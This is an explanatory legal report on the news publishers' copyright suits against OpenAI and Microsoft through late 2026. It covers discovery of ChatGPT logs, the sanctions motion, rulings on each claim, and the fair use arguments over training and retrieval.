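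OpenAI objected on behalf of its users, who had no part in the case and no chance to oppose the disclosure. In its appeal to Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, OpenAI (2025) called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reported that the company also argued that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant. Even by that figure, about 2,000 would be relevant. News Plaintiffs (2025) dismissed the privacy concern as "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

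The judges sided with the publishers. In December, Judge Wang refused to reconsider her order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she ruled OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order. Judge Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

By then OpenAI had handed over a version with more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, but the publishers say it still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes their articles harder to find.

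### The motion for sanctions

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI for withholding evidence. The request came from 17 media organisations, including the Times and the New York Daily News, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI spent two years telling the court that it could not readily search its training data or chat logs for their work, when it had already searched both. They rely on April 2026 testimony from Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's designated witness. By their account, a company project called Giraffe had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations by June 2023, removed personal details from them, and built tools to test for regurgitation. OpenAI also had a second set of 10 million. The test results are redacted, but they could be very informative because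 OpenAI produced them for its own use and some date from before the lawsuit.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered the company to keep logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI publicly opposed the order because it covered chats that users had chosen to erase. The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting logs and, partly as a result, replaced about a tenth of the conversations chosen for the sample of 20 million. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. Such a shortage would matter more for the claims about retrieval than for those about memorization.

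These are allegations, but Judge Wang had already ruled against OpenAI on part of the conduct behind them. She found that Monaco was poorly prepared for his first deposition, and that the pattern of objections and his resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. But she denied, at least for the time being, the publishers' request for OpenAI's regurgitation tests from after the lawsuit began.

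The publishers want the judge to:

- bar OpenAI from using the 20 million sample for any purpose;
- treat substantial and systematic regurgitation as established, and stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise;
- tell the jury about these findings and about the deleted logs;
- make OpenAI pay the legal and expert costs of obtaining the evidence.

OpenAI answered in August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the exchange of evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), from Mealey’s, reports OpenAI's argument that the publishers had based their request on routine practices and had mischaracterized events. OpenAI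 had said in May that the publishers had been able to inspect the set of 78 million conversations since April 2025. The publishers find this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's long fight against producing those conversations.

The motion was still pending on 4 September 2026, when both sides asked for judgment without a trial. If the judge grants the motion in full, OpenAI will no longer be able to use its figure of 24 cases in 20 million, and the jury will have to accept that regurgitation was substantial, regardless of what is in the surviving logs. That would be a severe penalty, since none of the rates OpenAI attributes to the publishers' experts comes close to supporting such a finding for ordinary chats. A narrower ruling could exclude the sample without deciding how common regurgitation was. The parties would then have to argue that question using the 88 million older conversations and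 the studies in which experts prompted the models directly.

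## What the court has done with the claims, 2024 to 2026

Three of the Times's seven counts are permanently out of the case, and a fourth may remain only formally. The main claim, direct copyright infringement, is still in the case, but Judge Stein has not yet ruled on fair use, the main defence to it.

He first ruled on the claims in a short order of 26 March 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025) reported. He gave his reasons nine days later in *Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which also covered suits by the Center for Investigative Reporting and by eight newspapers, including the New York Daily News. These cases now proceed together with other suits against OpenAI, including book authors' suits, as *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

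The companies had asked the judge to dismiss only parts of the case. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they make a plausible claim, so a count can survive without a finding of infringement.

| Count | What happened | Position after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Direct infringement | Stein refused to exclude copying from 2019 and 2020 | Alive |
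| II. Vicarious infringement | The companies did not ask him to dismiss it | Alive |
| III. Contributory infringement by Microsoft, through OpenAI | Stein refused to let the Times add new theories | Doubtful |
| IV. Contributory infringement, through users | Survived in 2025; the Times dropped it after a Supreme Court ruling | Dismissed for good |
| V. Removal of copyright management information | Dismissed in 2025, but the Times could try again | Alive against OpenAI |
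| VI. Misappropriation | Dismissed in 2025 | Dismissed for good |
| VII. Trademark dilution | The Times dropped it | Dismissed for good |

### The April 2025 opinion

A copyright owner must sue within three years of when it discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement. OpenAI argued that the Times was too late to sue over the training sets for GPT-2 and GPT-3. It cited the newspaper's own November 2020 article reporting that OpenAI had trained a model on nearly a trillion words from the internet. Stein held that this was not enough to alert the Times to the copying of its own articles, and that copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet. OpenAI can raise the point again if it finds better evidence. The ruling matters because the Times's best figures on training data come from GPT-2 and GPT-3.

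The Times did worse on copyright management information. It argued that OpenAI must have removed the copyright notices because GPT-4's output lacked them. Stein was not convinced, because the outputs were extracts and the notices could have stayed in the training set without appearing in an answer. The Daily News papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting had named two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that extract an article's text from a webpage without the copyright notice, and their claims against OpenAI went ahead. The Times later amended its complaint, and by September 2026 OpenAI was again defending a claim of this kind from the newspaper.

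A related claim, that the companies distributed copies without the notices, failed in all three suits. In the Times's suit, the reason was again that the outputs were extracts. Stein observed that essentially all the continuations in Exhibit J, the Times's 100 examples, stop mid-sentence.

The exhibit also weakened the misappropriation claim. Federal copyright law overrides most state-law claims that protect the same rights, with a narrow exception for "hot news". The exception requires free-riding, which here means selling someone else's news as one's own. But the people who wrote the prompts had named or quoted the articles, so they knew where the text came from. The answers about Wirecutter's recommendations credited Wirecutter, and product reviews are not breaking news. Stein accepted that the companies may well have harmed Wirecutter, but held that the harm was a matter for copyright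 law.

Stein dismissed the part of the Center for Investigative Reporting's case about "abridgments", mostly bullet-point summaries of its articles, because the summaries took facts and rephrased them. OpenAI now cites that ruling against the Times's complaint that ChatGPT closely summarizes its work.

### Cox v. Sony and the case against Microsoft

In 2025 Stein let the claim over users' infringement go ahead because, in New York's federal courts, a company could be liable if it had reason to know of infringement and materially contributed to it. The defendants relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that protected the makers of video recorders, which have many lawful uses. Stein replied that the decision had not dealt with material contribution, and that a video recorder, unlike a language model, does not contain the copied works.

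The Supreme Court ruled out that approach on 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. It held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended the service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts or that the service has no substantial lawful use. ChatGPT has many lawful uses, and training a chatbot to refuse requests for old articles is hard to describe as encouraging infringement.

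In *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (June 2026), the Times gave up its claim about users. It also dropped its trademark claim to narrow the case, although OpenAI had not asked Stein to dismiss that claim in 2025 and had failed to get the Daily News papers' trademark claim dismissed.

The Times wanted to keep Count III, its claim that Microsoft contributed to OpenAI's infringement, by rewriting it to fit *Cox*. It proposed to allege that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe and had supplied it with tools tailored to infringement. Most of the details are redacted, but in the visible text the Times refers to services whose "principal object" was "to download copyrighted works", including its own. That is a more serious allegation than renting OpenAI a supercomputer, if the evidence supports it.

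Judge Stein did not let the Times and the Daily News papers add a new contributory infringement claim. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes his order of 6 August. He found that the papers had not shown good cause for adding new theories. He also dismissed their claims about users and trademarks with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again.

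The dismissal covers contributory claims that depend on infringement by users, while Count III depends on infringement by OpenAI. But Count III, as filed, alleges material contribution, which is no longer enough after *Cox*, so the Times probably has to rely on its direct and vicarious claims against Microsoft. The Times filed its third amended complaint on 21 August without the new theories, and two weeks later Microsoft asked for judgment on everything that remained.

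The related suits have followed a similar course. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed two claims by Ziff Davis and part of a third, but let three others continue. In August 2026 he dismissed Ziff Davis's contributory and trademark claims. He dismissed those about newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, so the company could bring them again.

### The motions of 4 September 2026

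OpenAI, Microsoft and the five groups of news publishers all asked for summary judgment on the same day. A judge can grant it only where no material fact is in genuine dispute.

The publishers' 92-page motion asks for judgment on liability at five stages, according to PPC Land: acquiring the articles, training on them, "grounding" (the publishers' word for retrieval), producing outputs, and a fifth that is redacted. The Times asks for judgment only on articles where 80% of the article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. A jury would decide the rest.

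Both sides have to address two California rulings from June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". He did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company later settled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but on limited evidence. He wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" because their products could flood the market with competing works.

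Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* binds Stein, but OpenAI cites both as findings that training is transformative. According to Axios, the Times replies that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that the models' outputs competed with their work. That answers *Kadrey*, which was decided on the lack of such evidence, better than it answers *Bartz*.

*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Google Books case, does bind Stein, because it came from the federal appeals court above him. Google had scanned whole books to make them searchable and showed users short snippets. The appeals court ruled that this was fair use.

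### Is training on news fair use?

**Purpose.** OpenAI argues that reporters write for human readers, whereas it used the articles to teach a model facts about the world and how language works. The publishers argue that OpenAI's purpose is the same as theirs, to deliver news to readers. They also rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court asked what justified the copying. According to PayAuthors, the publishers say the defendants had no justification because the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalize.

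This is awkward for OpenAI, because its earlier statement that no single source mattered much to its models makes the copying harder to justify. OpenAI can answer that it needed a broad range of text, even if it could have done without any one publisher. On training alone, its argument about purpose still looks stronger, because most uses of a language model have nothing to do with reading the news.

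OpenAI adds that the Times uses OpenAI's models through a tool called ChatExplorer. This may not help OpenAI much. In an earlier ruling, described in SDNY Blog's *New York Times AI Use Not Relevant to Microsoft's Fair Use Defense*, Magistrate Judge Wang refused to order the Times to hand over material on its use of AI because the defendants had not shown that it was relevant.

News is published and largely factual, which favours fair use when a court considers the nature of the works. OpenAI chose examples that help its case: sports results from July 1941, the television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. A long investigation or a restaurant review contains far more original expression.

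On the amount copied, the publishers stress that the companies copied whole articles. OpenAI replies that Google also copied whole books, and that the court in the Google Books case cared about how much text reached the public. The plaintiffs' researchers in that case extracted 16% of a book. OpenAI compares this with the publishers' experts' results, which averaged under 4.4% of an article among those that yielded any text.

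Market harm is the most disputed factor, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, found in data on individual users that taking up ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI also notes that the Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025 and that its revenue has risen since ChatGPT came out.

The revenue figures are weak evidence, since a growing company can still lose sales. Goldfarb's approach is better because he compares the same people before and after a change in their habits, though it could miss a loss if people who took up ChatGPT were also becoming more interested in news. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized his work but did no such analysis of their own. The publishers answer that they don't have to, because fair use is a defence and the defendants must prove it.

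They cite Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic, whose chief executive said that by June 2025 OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, compared with 18 for Google. These figures suggest that OpenAI returns little traffic to publishers, but they don't measure how many readers publishers have lost.

OpenAI also says that more than 95% of the Times articles in the case appeared before the company was founded. Chatbot answers about the news of 1975 seem unlikely to draw many subscribers away from the Times today.

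### Lost licence fees and "market dilution"

The publishers have two other theories of harm that do not depend on lost traffic. One is that AI companies already pay for news, so copying it without payment deprives publishers of fees. PPC Land notes that the Times has sued three AI companies while licensing its work to a fourth. The fourth is Amazon, which signed a deal with the Times in May 2025. OpenAI's own agreements with the Associated Press and Axel Springer also show that publishers can sell licenses to their work.

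Counting lost licensing fees as harm is circular, because nobody owes a fee for a fair use. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York counted lost fees when a company photocopied journal articles that it could easily have licensed. But in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), which OpenAI cites, the same court refused to count fees for a transformative use. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the lost-fee argument in cases about AI training. The licensing evidence is therefore unlikely to help the publishers much unless they first win on the purpose of the use.

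The other theory is market dilution, which comes from Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey*. He reasoned that a model can harm writers by filling the market with cheap substitutes, even if it never copies a sentence, and suggested that news might be especially vulnerable. The publishers calculate that one million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 to generate at OpenAI's published prices, or less than a cent each. They point to Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

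These figures show that flooding the market is cheap, but not that it has harmed the Times. Local papers seem more exposed than a newspaper with 12 million subscribers. The theory is also new, and Chhabria appeared to acknowledge that no court had decided a case on it.

Three days before the motions, the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) opposed it, arguing that training is fair use and that Chhabria was wrong. The statement said he had treated training and output as a single use, when courts have to judge each use separately. It also objected that copyright protects a writer's words but does not give anyone a right to be free of competition in the same genre. The department noted that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and that she did not owe him money for everything she later published.

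The legal point is serious, but one novelist cannot produce a million articles for $6,800, so the comparison with Didion leaves out scale, which was Chhabria's main concern.

The filing is advisory, and Stein is free to disagree with it. Federal law lets the department tell a court about the government's interests in a case, but the department is not a party to this one. Much of the statement concerns AI policy, including competition with other countries and the risk that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies. The government has not always taken this view. The US Copyright Office appeared to endorse a theory like Chhabria's in a May 2025 report, but the department says that report deserves no deference.

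Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that several of the briefs OpenAI was quoting included attacks on the market dilution theory.

The ruling on training could also settle the claim over copyright management information. OpenAI argues that if training is fair use, removing the notices did not aid any infringement. It also says that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 alleged regurgitations. OpenAI describes the loss of the notices as a side effect, but the publishers say its extraction tools were designed to remove them.

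### Retrieval and the implied licence

OpenAI defends Browse, its retrieval feature, on much the same grounds as training. It says Browse takes only a relevant excerpt from each page, does not show that excerpt to the user, and limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer. OpenAI relies on the Google Books ruling that copyright does not protect against a sale lost because a snippet gave the reader the fact they wanted.

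The argument is weaker for retrieval than for training, because retrieval often serves the same purpose as a news article, which is to tell someone what happened today. The publishers quote Microsoft's lead counsel as saying chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question", according to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026). They also say that Microsoft's own records show lower click-through rates in Copilot than in ordinary Bing searches for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis. Redactions hide the size of the difference, but this is still the most direct evidence of substitution in the case, because it compares two ways of presenting the same publishers' work.

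The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also treats the two uses differently, arguing that training was likely fair use but reproducing fetched pages likely was not. The Justice Department confined its argument to training and accepted that some outputs may not be transformative.

Until Stein rules on sanctions, the publishers are seeking judgment on the retrieval claim only against Microsoft, as they are with chatbot outputs. OpenAI wants him to decide the retrieval claim against it now.

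OpenAI's second defence is that the publishers implicitly gave permission. In March 2023 OpenAI announced ChatGPT-User, the name under which Browse visits websites, and explained how to block it with two lines in robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper did not block ChatGPT-User for nearly a year. OpenAI cites *Field v. Google* (2006), in which a Nevada court found that a website owner had implicitly licensed Google's stored copies by not opting out when he knew how.

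The publishers answer that copyright law does not require owners to opt out, and that they objected anyway through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. The dates help the Times because it had changed its terms and sued by the end of 2023, and a company can hardly infer consent from someone who is suing it. OpenAI's best reply is that in August 2023 the Times blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but did not block ChatGPT-User, which could look deliberate.

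An earlier ruling from Stein's court also weakens OpenAI's implied-licence defence. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), another judge rejected the same defence from a company that sent its customers extracts from news stories. She worried that publishers could not use robots.txt to tell a crawler which uses they allowed. OpenAI says its separately named crawlers solve that problem. Even if Stein agrees, the defence would cover only copies made before each publisher blocked Browse, and it would not cover training.

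Both defendants have asked for a hearing. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reported that the publishers, in their opposition filed on 23 October, accused the companies of wanting a world in which they can freely copy entire articles. As of early November, the court had not ruled on the motions.
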